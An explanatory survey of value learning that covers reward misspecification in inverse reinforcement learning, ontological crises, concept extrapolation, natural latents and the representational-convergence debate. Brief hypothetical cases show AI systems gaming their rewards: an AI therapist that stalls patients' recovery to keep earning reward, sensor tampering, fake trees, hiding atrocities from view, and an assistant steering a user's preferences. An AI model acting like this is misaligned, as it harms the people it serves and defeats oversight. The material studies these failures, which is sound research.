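1. Whenever f(R̂) = g(R), the distance between R̂ and R is at most ε.
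2. Whenever f gives the same policy for two reward functions, the distance between them is at most ε. Otherwise the learner could go wrong even with the right model.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce, so the learner never sees behaviour it considers impossible.
4. f and g are not the same, since otherwise there is no misspecification.

For the distance between reward functions, the 2024 paper uses the 0-to-1 scale mentioned earlier, which is called STARC. To compute it, first replace each reward function R by c(R), the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and redistribution. "Smallest" refers to the ordinary length ‖·‖ of the list of rewards, the square root of the sum of their squares. Then divide c(R) by its length to get s(R), which removes differences of scale. (If c(R) is zero, s(R) is zero too.) The distance is

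d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖.

Suppose Alice chooses between the café, the park and the gym every day, and her choice has no later effects. Her true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and the learner infers 2, 0 and 1. Here, shaping only adds a constant to all three numbers, so the smallest versions are (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0). Each has length √2. After each is divided by its length, the difference between them has length 1, and the distance is half that, or 0.5.

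The distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and 1 exactly when they rank them in opposite orders. It is 0.5 when one function ranks some policies above others and the other ranks them all equally. A small distance also limits the possible harm. If a system switches to a policy that R̂ rates at least as highly as the old one, the loss under R, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. If the distance is large, some such switch does substantial harm.

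This test is demanding because it covers the whole ordering of policies. Switching Alice from the park to the gym would count as an improvement under the inferred rewards, even though it makes her worse off. But the café ranks first under both reward functions, so a system that simply maximised the inferred rewards would not harm her.

### Errors that do no harm

A wrong β only changes the scale of the inferred rewards, as in the café example, so it does not affect their order. The same is true of the noise parameter in the causal entropy model.

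The result assumes unlimited data and a person who follows the Boltzmann formula with the same positive β in every situation. If Alice is careful about money and careless about food, the learner will overestimate how much she cares about money relative to food. Even with a single β, the scale matters in cases like the café's entrance fee.

Skalse and Abate prove that β is the only thing the Boltzmann model can get wrong without risking errors in the ordering of policies. If the learner only needs to find the best policies, the model can be wrong in many more ways, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Someone who chooses the best action nine times in ten, and otherwise picks at random, meets this condition. The model that assumes every choice is optimal is not robust to any misspecification.

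### Errors that can reverse the answer

Small errors in the observed policy can do much more harm. Suppose one person prefers the café and goes there on 50.5% of her afternoons, while another prefers the park and goes to the café on 49.5% of hers. Their policies are almost identical, but the distance between their reward functions is 1. At β = 1, the café is better for the first person by only 0.02, so confusing her with the second would hardly matter. At β = 0.01, it is better by 2, and we can't tell from her behaviour which β is right.

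Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in the policy can reverse the inferred ordering under any continuous behavioural model, meaning one in which small changes in the rewards cause only small changes in behaviour. Excluding reward functions with small values does not help, because potential shaping can make the rewards large while leaving a slight preference unchanged.

More surprisingly, a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct ordering of policies, as Skalse and Abate showed in 2024. In their 2023 paper, they had shown that a wrong rate can change which policies come out best, but had presumed that a nearly correct rate would lead to a nearly correct ordering. If a behavioural model is unaffected by potential shaping, as all the standard ones are, it is not ε-robust to any error in the discount rate, however small, for any ε below 0.5. This holds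 in every environment where actions affect what happens next.

The two-state world shows why. With a potential of 10 for B, the shaped rewards were 9 for going there and −1 for each later step, which cancel out at a discount rate of 0.9. Suppose Alice really is indifferent and her discount rate is 0.89, but the learner assumes 0.9. Her behaviour then fits the shaped rewards as well as it fits rewards of zero. If the learner returns the shaped rewards, then at Alice's real discount rate, going to B and staying there appears to be worth

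9 − 0.89/(1 − 0.89) ≈ 0.91.

With potentials a hundred times larger, which fit her behaviour equally well, it appears to be worth about 91. A learner with a nearly correct discount rate can therefore infer a strong preference when the person is indifferent.

In general, if the potential is Φ in B and 0 in A, the spurious value is Φ(γ₁ − γ₂)/(1 − γ₂), where γ₁ is the assumed discount rate and γ₂ is the real one. The error is proportional to both the mistake in the discount rate and Φ, and a Φ of any size is consistent with the behaviour.

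A system that also plans with the wrong rate would avoid this trap, since at 0.9 the shaped rewards are worth nothing. More generally, if Alice is Boltzmann-rational and the environment stays the same, using the same wrong rate for inference and planning makes the two errors cancel, so the system will choose the actions she chose most often, which are her best ones. The danger is that someone later corrects the rate or uses the rewards in a different environment.

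Nobody knows people's discount rates to within 0.01, and published estimates vary widely. If people discount hyperbolically, they have no single rate. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounters.

An error in the transition probabilities has the same kind of effect, because it changes the averages that redistribution preserves. Skalse and Abate give the example of a grid with slippery ground, where a person who tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one person gets a reward of 1 for each of these moves, while another gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. The signs are reversed for moves to the left, and moving straight up or down earns nothing. Trying to step right earns both people 1 on average, so they behave identically. On dry ground, where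 people always move in the direction they intend, the first walks right and the second walks left.

A learner that judges the ground correctly can still make this error if it misjudges what Alice believes about the ground, because her plans depend on her beliefs.

### How much the worst case matters

These theorems describe the worst case over a set of reward functions. A model counts as not robust if the learner could confuse even one pair, even if it would almost always get the answer right. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, and suggest that restricting the set could remove some of the pairs that cause trouble. For example, if only one transition in the environment can carry a reward, a wrong discount rate no longer affects which policies are optimal. More realistically, the analyst might believe that the true reward function is probably simple, and use a learner that looks for simple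 ones. If the model is robust within the set of simple reward functions, the learner's answer is then probably close to the true reward function.

In the two-state world, it is enough to require that rewards depend only on the state where a step begins. This rules out the shaped rewards, because they differ between staying in A and leaving it. But it also rules out the possibility that Alice dislikes the journey. Any restriction helps only if the true reward function satisfies it. An engineer who wants to infer how drivers trade time against tolls can probably list everything that matters. An ambitious value learner would need a list of everything a person cares about, which is a large part of what it was supposed to learn.

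A limit on the size of the rewards also helps, but only for large preferences. With potentials of at most 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount rate adds about 0.91 to the value of going to B, which would outweigh a preference worth 0.5 but not one worth 20.

The maze experiments are more encouraging than the theorems. The exact calculation wrongly assumed that everyone was optimal, yet it earned over 96% of the maximum reward with both kinds of noiseless hyperbolic discounter and over 97% with the two people who misjudged the odds of slipping. It did worse with the short-sighted planner, earning 87.5%. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality worked well with noiseless people because the learner only has to notice which square the person ends up on, then go there and stay. Most of what people want is harder to infer. The same calculation almost completely failed with a Boltzmann-rational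 person, so even in simple mazes some wrong assumptions greatly reduced the reward.

### Options that the person never considered

The learner can also be wrong about the person's options, as in the example of the closed park. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she has not noticed the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that thinks she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

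They simulated such errors in four grid worlds that contained lava and a goal. A simulated person picked the best route she was considering, and a robot inferred her rewards on the assumption that she had been choosing from a different set of routes. They then measured how much worse the robot did than it would have done with the right set. In most trials the error made no difference, but the averages varied greatly:

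| What the robot gets wrong | Average loss |
| --- | --- |
| It overlooks some routes, but the person considered the best one | 0.04 |
| It adds extra routes, but the person considered the best one | −0.04 |
| Each considers some routes that the other does not, but the person considered the best one | −0.001 |
| It adds extra routes, including one better than any the person considered | 0.23 |
| Each considers some routes that the other does not, and the person missed the best one | 2.06 |

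The first two averages are exact opposites. If the person would pick the same route from either set, mistaking one set for the other helps as much as the reverse mistake hurts. Freedman and colleagues prove that, in that case, the expected loss is zero when both mistakes are equally likely.

The largest single loss was 24.7, in the class where the average was 2.06. In that class, the person's choice can be the worst route the robot considers. In one example, she considered only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot had not considered the other bad route but had considered several shorter ones with less lava, so it inferred that she wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible.

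Such errors can be ordinary. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests the end of a journey. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, so it assumed that she had rejected a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. The resulting loss was 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should assume too many options rather than too few. This makes the worst kind of error less likely, but it would not have helped the shopper, because the robot's mistake was to assume she had seen the second pack. They also suggest that the robot could check with the person when a choice looks implausible. Asking the shopper whether she had seen the cheaper peanuts would probably have solved the problem.

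### Mistaking value for reward

A learner can know Alice's options and still misunderstand what she is comparing. This happened in the three-state world, where the learner mistook value for reward. Marklund and colleagues define a degree of confusion, written here as b, which is 0 if the learned reward contains no value and 1 if it consists of nothing else. Apart from scale and an added constant,

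learned reward = (1 − b) × true reward + b × value.

With the numbers used earlier, the learned reward of the second state (the means to the end) is about 17.8b − 1. Once b exceeds about 0.13, a system that maximises the learned reward stays in that state for ever, which is the worst policy in this world. So a reward function that is 87% correct in this sense can lead to the worst policy.

When people compare single steps, b is 1, and the method can fail even if the reward M for the end is not large. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward then leads to the worst policy whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), where ε is the chance of leaving the common state. For ε = 1/15, this threshold is about 1.08. The end is worth pursuing only if M is greater than 1, so in this world the method fails in almost every case where the person would want the system to pursue the end.

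Their most practical example is a hypothetical AI therapist. A therapist treating obsessive handwashing may ask a patient to resist the urge for a minute, and then for longer and longer periods. Suppose an AI therapist learns its reward function from people's choices between transcripts of such sessions. It will probably learn to value the first short periods of resistance, which are a step towards a cure. But a cured patient stops coming and provides no more reward, so the system could earn the most reward by never asking for more than a minute. A developer who noticed this could correct it by hand, but the system might then settle on another intermediate step.

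If people judge each action by its advantage, meaning how much worse it is than the best action available, then in theory a learner that mistakes advantage for reward still finds the policies that are optimal under the true reward. The advantage is the true reward shaped with the value function as the potential, so it includes the subtraction that is missing when the learner mistakes value for reward. But Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and others (2024) in which the learned reward only approximated the advantage, and agents that maximised it did poorly.

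## Keeping the target fixed while the learner's model and concepts change

The values that a learner infers from Alice's behaviour can change even if Alice and the record of her behaviour stay the same. The learner can't observe her values directly, so its model contains a variable called "reward" or "utility", which training adjusts until the model predicts her behaviour well. After the learner gets a larger model or new concepts, a different setting of that variable may predict her behaviour best, or the variable may come to stand for something else.

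### Values as hidden variables

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses but nobody observes. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt explains why a model can predict well and still get a latent variable wrong. Fitting a model to more and more data will normally find the correct parameters if some setting of them matches how the data arise. If no setting does, there may be nothing correct to find. He compares this to fitting a straight line to a curve. With plenty of data the line may fit well, but its slope depends on which part of the curve the data came from.

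One of his examples is a shopper who prefers cold drinks on warm days. Suppose Alice buys a cold drink on 80% of days and a hot one on the rest. The record includes the weather, but the learner's first model ignores it. With β = 1, the learner infers that cold drinks are better by 1.39. Its next model includes the weather. Four days in five were warm, and Alice bought a cold drink on 95% of the warm days and 20% of the cool ones. The learner now infers that cold drinks are better by 2.94 on warm days and worse by 1.39 on cool days. The first number depended on the mix of warm and cool days in the record. In a town where every day is cool, an assistant that relied on it would bring Alice a cold drink when she wanted a hot one on four days out of five.

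A model that omits the weather can also go wrong in less obvious ways. It may attribute the weather's effect to something else that coincides with warm days, or it may estimate utilities that are closer together, so that noise explains more of her choices.

Steinhardt suggests judging an inferred utility function by its predictions in many different situations, including ones that never occurred. Every part of the function that could affect some action would then have to be right. He admits that it is unclear how to train a model this way, because nobody observes what would have happened. One reader of the essay was less worried, arguing that an AI capable of scientific research would notice that a straight line fits a curve badly and try other models until one fitted. That would probably work for the drinks, although the inferred values would keep changing until the search ended. Another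 reader suspected that a perfect model of a person might have to include every neuron in the brain, and then the search could be very long.

### Ninety-nine days of dull work

Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which a slightly wrong model of a person's goal predicts her behaviour less accurately than a completely wrong one. She spends 99 days on dull work in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she simply enjoys dull work is 99% accurate, because it fails only on the last day. A model that captured her goal perfectly would predict every day correctly, but one that has the goal slightly wrong and mispredicts two days is only 98% accurate.

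Accuracy ignores how confident each prediction was. The log score takes this into account by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to what actually happened. The best possible score is zero. If the learner thinks she enjoys dull work, it does best by giving dull work a probability of 99% every day, for an average log score of

0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ −0.056.

If a model of the goal gives the correct action the same probability p every day, its average score is ln p. It wins if p is greater than e^(−0.056), about 94.6%.

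| What the learner assumes | Accuracy | Log score over 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She enjoys dull work (99% every day) | 99% | −5.6 |
| She wants the goal (correct action gets 90% every day) | 100% | −10.5 |
| She wants the goal (correct action gets 97% every day) | 100% | −3.0 |
| She wants the goal (correct action gets 97% on 98 days and 40% on two) | 98% | −4.8 |

Suppose the developers choose between explanations by log score. As long as the learner's model of the goal assigns the correct action a probability of only 90%, they will conclude that she enjoys dull work. If an upgrade raises this to 97%, they will conclude that she wants the goal, although neither she nor the record has changed. Their conclusion also depends on the choice of score, since the model in the last row wins by log score but loses by accuracy, and the one in the second row does the opposite.

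In this example, a more capable learner gets closer to the truth, but this may not be typical. Steinhardt and Evans take seriously the argument that a good model of a person's goal could improve predictions, since someone studying for an exam behaves differently in many small ways from someone studying for fun. But they point to a discouraging precedent. Linguists believe that sentences have a tree structure, yet the language models that best predicted the next word treated text as a simple sequence. Modelling the tree structure improved predictions only in unusual cases, so it hardly affected the score. Modelling people's long-term plans correctly could likewise do little to improve predictions of their behaviour.

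The record may also leave out day 100. An internet company can see that a student reads course notes most evenings, but it probably can't see her take the exam or start the internship she gets as a result. It often has only short snapshots of many people, so it can't tell whether two people have different plans or are at different stages of the same one.

One way to find out what the person wants is to offer her a short-cut to the goal. If she enjoys the work she will probably carry on, and if she wants the goal she will take the short-cut. However, this test can fail with an addiction like that of the smoker described earlier. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everybody, perhaps because he denies the health risks or feels sure he would start again. The learner would still need an assumption about what counts as a mistake.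 One proposal is to give more weight to choices people make after long reflection, but it is hard to turn this into a safe and practical algorithm.

### Carrying a utility function into a new model of the world

The learner may also replace its ontology, the set of concepts in which it describes the world. The IRL methods described earlier define the reward function on the learner's list of states. If the learner adopts a new list, the old function is not defined on the new states. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. He imagines a system that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. The system defines temperature by the movement of atoms, but if it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms.

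Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the system's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world, not the readings, and a system could tamper with its sensors. He instead translates the new model's states into the old ones:

1. For each state in the new model, a map φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state in the old model. A second map goes in the other direction.
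2. To test the maps, start from a state in the new model and translate it into the old one. Predict there what an action will do, translate the prediction back, and compare it with the new model's own prediction. Do the same starting from the old model, and compare what the two models expect the agent to see.
3. Adjust both maps to make the total mismatch as small as possible. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ.
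4. Give each new state s its expected utility under the old function: U_new(s) = Σ φ(o|s) · U_old(o), where the sum runs over all old states o.

He tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the method matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched the new second and fourth squares with the old second and third, and split the new middle square about equally between those two. The right end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and the other squares get 0, which is what most people would expect.

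The result is less convincing if the agent wanted to stand in the second of the four squares. The same map then gives a utility of 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the middle one. If the agent's designers chose the second square because it was next to a window, the middle square should get 1 or 0, depending on where the window is. The map can't take the window into account, because de Blanc deliberately makes it depend only on the structure of the two models. He presents the method as an ad hoc first attempt that works for a limited class of models and would take too much computation for large ones.

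*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a system that programmers train to produce diamond. They label examples by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds atoms in the system's model of the world. The system then learns nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms. If the tool finds no carbon, the system becomes indifferent between all outcomes it considers likely. Its decisions then depend on the tiny probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist.

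Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* extends this to a system that can only consider universes made of classical atoms. The system's simplest explanation of quantum experiments is that a gigantic computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the system's camera shows. The system would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation.

Soares suggests that a system could go back to its labelled examples whenever its model improves and work out again what the labels referred to. In IRL, this would mean keeping the record of Alice's behaviour and repeating the inference with the new concepts. He finds the idea promising but far from usable, partly because people describe the world on several levels at once and rarely think about atoms. Repeating the inference may also produce different values, as the 99-day example shows.

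According to Arbital, the problem will probably arise long before any revolution in physics, for example when a system finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Having the system ask the programmers what they meant may not be enough, because it must first find them in its new model, and its description of them may use the old concepts.

### When one concept becomes two

After the diamond-making system discovers neutrons, its old concept of a carbon atom covers both carbon-12 and carbon-14, which has two more neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds but is heavier and radioactive, and the original goal does not determine whether a diamond made of it counts. Such a diamond might be acceptable if the programmers wanted diamonds for drill bits, but not if they wanted them for engagement rings. Arbital compares this to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees, which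 have some human mental abilities but not others. The old concept of a person did not divide minds into separate abilities, so anyone who redefines it in terms of those abilities is also deciding, perhaps without noticing, whether chimpanzees count.

Stuart Armstrong calls this breakdown of a concept "model splintering" and the concept's extension to the new situation "concept extrapolation". In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gives the example of temperature. The old idea of hot and cold developed into at least two concepts, the physicist's temperature and the feeling of warmth.

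Suppose an assistant has watched Alice turn up the heating every cold evening, and has inferred that a warm room has a reward of 1. Later its model separates the temperature of the air from how warm she feels. The two always rose and fell together in the record, so her behaviour fits either version of the reward:

| Situation | Reward if air temperature matters | Reward if feeling warm matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
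| Heated room, as in the record | 1 | 1 |
| Unheated room, as in the record | 0 | 0 |
| Cool room with an electric blanket | 0 | 1 |
| Heated room, but Alice has a fever and feels cold | 1 | 0 |

If the reward depends on feeling warm, as the electric blanket example suggests it should, then a drug that made Alice feel warm in a freezing room would also get a reward of 1, and she would probably object to it. She may want a mixture of the two, or something that neither the old concept nor the new ones capture.

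In Armstrong's approach, the system detects when two features that used to occur together no longer do, then generates several candidates for what the reward could mean. In one of his examples, every picture of a smiling person carries the word "happy" and all the others carry the word "sad". A system that learns to edit the text could produce miserable faces with "happy" written on them, so its candidates need to include a reward for smiles.

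The number of candidates can be very large. Armstrong describes pictures that show the same digit twice, one above the other. People see two features, but a learner could classify the pictures by any curve in either digit. Unlabelled pictures with different digits at the top and bottom would show which features are worth separating. So the versions of Alice's reward that a learner considers depend on what else it has seen, even if its record of her behaviour is the same.

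Fortune (2023) reported that Aligned AI, a company Armstrong co-founded, had tested an agent on the video game CoinRun, where an agent can learn to run to the lower right of the level instead of pursuing its real objective, the coin. The agent needed 50 examples with the coin in different places before it settled on the coin, though Armstrong saw good progress with half as many. The result is encouraging, but the agent had to choose between only two objectives, and the developers knew which was right.

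Armstrong hopes that the right candidate will often be easy to find. If a system learns from videos of happy people, the theory that best fits its training is that the videos themselves are valuable. But he thinks a system with a good model of the world would rank the happiness of real people not far behind, and well ahead of something unrelated such as stock prices, though he says he has not proved this. He also thinks no theory guarantees that concept extrapolation will succeed or that it will fail, because there is no true essence of human values to find. He points out that "all men are created equal" eventually helped lead to votes for women, which its authors had not intended. If several extensions of a value are legitimate, the inference has no single answer to converge to.

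### Things that exist only in the person's model

Alice's values depend on her own concepts, even if the learner improves its concepts. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth gave the resulting difficulty its name and argued that people mostly value things they infer from what they see and hear, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. They also want these things to be real. If Alice's friend went missing ten years ago, she wants the friend to be alive and happy, even if she never finds out.

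A system that only tries to make the world look good to Alice could therefore go badly wrong. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. People rank a world low when they notice mass graves in it, which happens mainly when the pictures come from the news. The AI may conclude that they want mass killings kept out of the news.

To serve what Alice cares about, the AI has to know what her concepts refer to, and some may refer to nothing. Suppose she wants the ghosts of her grandparents to be happy. The AI could use her model of the world, which contains ghosts, but that model may make bad predictions. If it uses its own model, which contains no ghosts, her wish has nothing to apply to. Wentworth considers this a more serious problem than the one Steinhardt described. Designers can improve the AI's model of the world, but they cannot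 choose Alice's, and her values depend on hers even where it is wrong.

Wentworth adds that even a perfectly rational person's choices cannot show how much she cares about a stranger whose happiness she will never affect.

*The AI is the model* reaches the more radical conclusion that developers cannot extract a person's values from one AI system and plug them into another, because a new model would change part of what the values mean. For example, wanting to go to the gym makes sense only in a description of the world that includes people and gyms. In principle, an AI might translate this wish into a utility function over complete histories of the physical world, but that function would be far too large to build or use. A function short enough to use would depend on the AI's own abstractions.

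### Concepts that are certain to translate

Some concepts survive a change of model, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that certain conditions guarantee this. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variables must account for everything the two observations have in common.

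Take a gas that has settled to a uniform temperature, and let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two separate regions. Temperature then has two important properties:

- Mediation: if you already know the temperature, learning the state of one region tells you nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: you can work out the temperature from either region alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. They prove that if one agent's concept is a natural latent, the other agent can always compute it from its own hidden variables. This is because both regions contain the information about temperature, and the other agent's variables must capture everything the regions share. No weaker condition guarantees this. The other agent's hidden variable might be the complete state of X₁ or of X₂, so the concept has to be recoverable from each alone. An approximate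 version of the theorem holds when the two properties are only nearly true.

This would help with only one of the two concepts in the heating example. The temperature of the air in a room is close to a natural latent, but a learner can't work out from a patch of air how warm Alice feels. Her feeling might be a natural latent over other observations, such as what she says and whether she shivers, but only if the learner could infer it from each of these alone and they are otherwise unrelated. The theorem does not show that the things people value are natural latents. It also applies only where the two agents make the same predictions, and a much more capable learner will often predict better than Alice.

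### Will capable learners share human concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell think that different minds largely share concepts by default. A baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so it must already have a good idea of what the word might refer to. Researchers have also found what look like human concepts inside neural networks, and different networks seem to represent many things in similar ways. If this continues as models improve, a more capable learner should more easily identify what Alice cares about.

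*Some thoughts on human abstractions* gives reasons to expect the opposite. A system that predicts what people will say about trees needs to learn how people recognise them, including that a good fake fools them. It has less use for the concept people are trying to refer to, which they might reach only after years of studying biology and which may not be well defined. An AI that maximised the number of things people recognise as trees could give us convincing fakes. The essay also predicts that as a system becomes more capable, the concepts it uses for its own best predictions will differ more from human ones. One reader replied that a system working in the real world, with people correcting it, would have to learn what their words refer to. The author answered that papier-mâché trees could fool those people too. Still, much of the author's remaining optimism rests on the possibility that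 some abstractions are universal.

Since 2024 the debate has centred on the Platonic representation hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' proposal that more capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. Researchers test this by giving two models the same inputs and checking whether inputs that are similar for one are also similar for the other.

Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the idea that better models represent things in more similar ways, and extends it to people. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared the internal representations of over 600 models with human brain activity. Models that performed better were also more similar to the brain, and the correlation between performance and similarity was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. During training, similarity to the brain increased before performance did. *Local Intrinsic Dimension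 of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that models that generalise better tend to be more similar both to other models and to the brain.

But size alone can raise these scores. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes an experiment comparing trained language models with untrained ones of the same size and design. After the researchers controlled for the number of dimensions in the representations, larger models' advantage shrank or reversed.

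*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two such effects in comparisons between models. On many measures, models with more dimensions get higher similarity scores even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers, so they are more likely to produce a good match by chance than models with fewer layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that they no longer corresponded, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

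After this correction, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. The same inputs were still close neighbours across models, though the distances between them differed. Comparing neighbours is much less vulnerable to chance. With 1,001 inputs, two unrelated models' lists of each input's 10 nearest neighbours will overlap by only 1% on average.

Work from October 2026 has reopened the question. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction for choosing the best pair of layers can remove the trend in overall similarity, and conclude that convergence in overall structure is still an open question. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found almost the reverse of Gröger and colleagues' result. Across a range of open-weight language models, similarity was strong in overall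 structure and weaker locally. The choice of inputs may explain part of the difference, since a broad sample of sentences mainly tests whether models separate topics, while closely matched sentences can test finer distinctions. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also points out that the local and global measures do not compare the same kind of thing, so a contrast between them is hard to interpret.

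Similar representations may also come from similar designs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models with random parameters had more similar representations than trained ones. The trained models' representations were similar mainly before the models reached a decision, and were most similar on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Two systems could therefore represent Alice's situation in much the same way and still reach different conclusions about what she wants.

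For value learning, it matters most whether models share the concepts that people's values depend on. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) asked 20 people and five language models to rate 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions, including space, time, causality and emotion. They also recorded the brain activity of a storyteller and 22 listeners. Both sets of ratings helped explain how the listeners' brain activity followed the storyteller's, and the larger models were closer to the human ratings. Models and people differed most on animacy, emotion and socialness, which probably matter more to people's values than space or time. The newest of the five models was GPT-4.1, from 2025, so today's models may have closed some of the gap.

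## Following a person whose values or choices change

Suppose Alice spends half her free afternoons at the café in January and eight in ten there in June. Even if the learner keeps the same model and concepts, it has to infer why her choices changed. The café may always have suited her better than the park, and she needed time to find out. She may have grown to love it because she spent so much time there. Or an assistant may have kept booking the café until she got used to it.

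The record of behaviour can look the same in all these cases but support different conclusions. If Alice was learning, her choices in June are better evidence than those in January of what she wanted all along. If her time in the café changed her values, her choices in each month accurately reflect her values at that time, and the learner needs a way to determine which values to serve. If the assistant caused the change, a learner that simply follows the latest data lets the assistant set its own target.

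### A person who is still learning

IRL usually treats a person's behaviour as the product of a fixed policy. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person who improves with practice while her true reward function stays the same. At each step she chooses an action and learns its reward. An observer sees only her choices and tries to infer the reward function from them.

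In one of the two models, the person may learn in any way, as long as her total regret (what she loses by not always taking the best action) grows more slowly than the number of steps. For example, her regret might be at most the square root of the number of steps, which is 100 after 10,000 steps.

The observer can then do well by crudely guessing that her latest choice is worth 1 and everything else 0. A system that acts on this guess copies her, one step behind. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most 1 on the first step, when it has nothing to copy. On every later step it loses what she lost on the step before. Its total loss is therefore at most 1 + 100 = 101, or about 0.01 per step. In a task with several states, the system copies her latest choice in each state, and the 1 in the bound becomes the number of states.

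This guarantee covers only performance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that the inferred reward function gets closer to the true one. Suppose Alice can go to three places, and she picks the café on the first day and never tries the others. She has no regret if the café is worth 1 and the others 0, or if all three are worth 1/3. The café's reward differs by 2/3 between these cases, so any guess is wrong by at least 1/3 in one of them. Over 10,000 steps, the observer's errors add up to at least 3,333 in at least one of them.

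The other model assumes more. Alice has an estimate of every reward and chooses by the Boltzmann formula as if her estimates were true. Her estimates approach the true rewards fast enough that their total error also grows more slowly than the number of steps. Because she keeps trying every option, her choices show how much she likes each one. The observer counts how often she has chosen each option so far and uses the Boltzmann formula to infer the rewards from those frequencies, as if she had known them from the start.

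Suppose Alice knows nothing about the café or the park and chooses between them at random for 100 afternoons. From then on she goes to the café 80% of the time, which means it is better by 1.39 if β = 1. The observer's estimate of this difference is 0.62 after 200 afternoons, 1.21 after 1,000 and 1.37 after 10,000, because her early choices distort it less as the record grows. An observer who knew when she stopped learning could ignore the first 100 afternoons and reach an accurate estimate sooner.

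Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in general. If the total error in Alice's own estimates grows with the square root of the number of steps, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the average error per step shrinks towards zero. But the observer has to know β, and the bound counts errors only after Alice has tried every option. The bound is also very loose if she rarely picks one of the options.

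Two further results are conjectures, one for tasks with a single state and one for tasks with several. If they hold, an observer of a Boltzmann learner can also learn to predict how she would choose if she knew her rewards perfectly, with a total error that grows with the square root of the number of steps. The bound on the error in the inferred rewards already gives some protection, because a system that is wrong by at most 0.1 about every reward loses at most 0.2 by picking the option that looks best. The conjectured bounds would be stronger because they do not get worse when she rarely picks some option.

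The way a person's behaviour changes as they learn can be evidence of what they value. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees a learner's successive policies and looks for a reward function that explains each change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only the agent's states and actions, but assumes the observer knows how fast the agent learns. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* found some small examples in which an observer could infer more from someone who was learning than from someone who was noisily rational. It also found that a wrong model of how the person learns can lead to poor inferences.

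### Values that depend on experience

These methods all assume that Alice valued the café equally in January and June. Wei Dai, a reader of *What is ambitious value learning?*, doubted this kind of assumption, and Shah proposed in reply to start from the person as they are now.

Suppose a year in the country would leave Alice preferring country life by 2, and a year in the city would leave her preferring city life by 2. With β = 1, she would then choose the country 88% of the time in the country simulation and 12% in the city simulation. A learner that pools equal amounts of data from both would infer that she is indifferent, because she chooses each option half the time overall. More data would make it more confident in this conclusion, although neither version of Alice is indifferent. Starting both simulations from the present Alice does not help, because she could still spend next year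 in either place.

Dai suggested learning in two stages. The system would first learn only how the present person wants to live while they work out their values. They might ask for a safe and supportive place to think, conversations with other people, and help with philosophical problems. Alice might say that she wants to try both the country and the city before she decides. The system would then learn the full utility function only from lives that meet these wishes.

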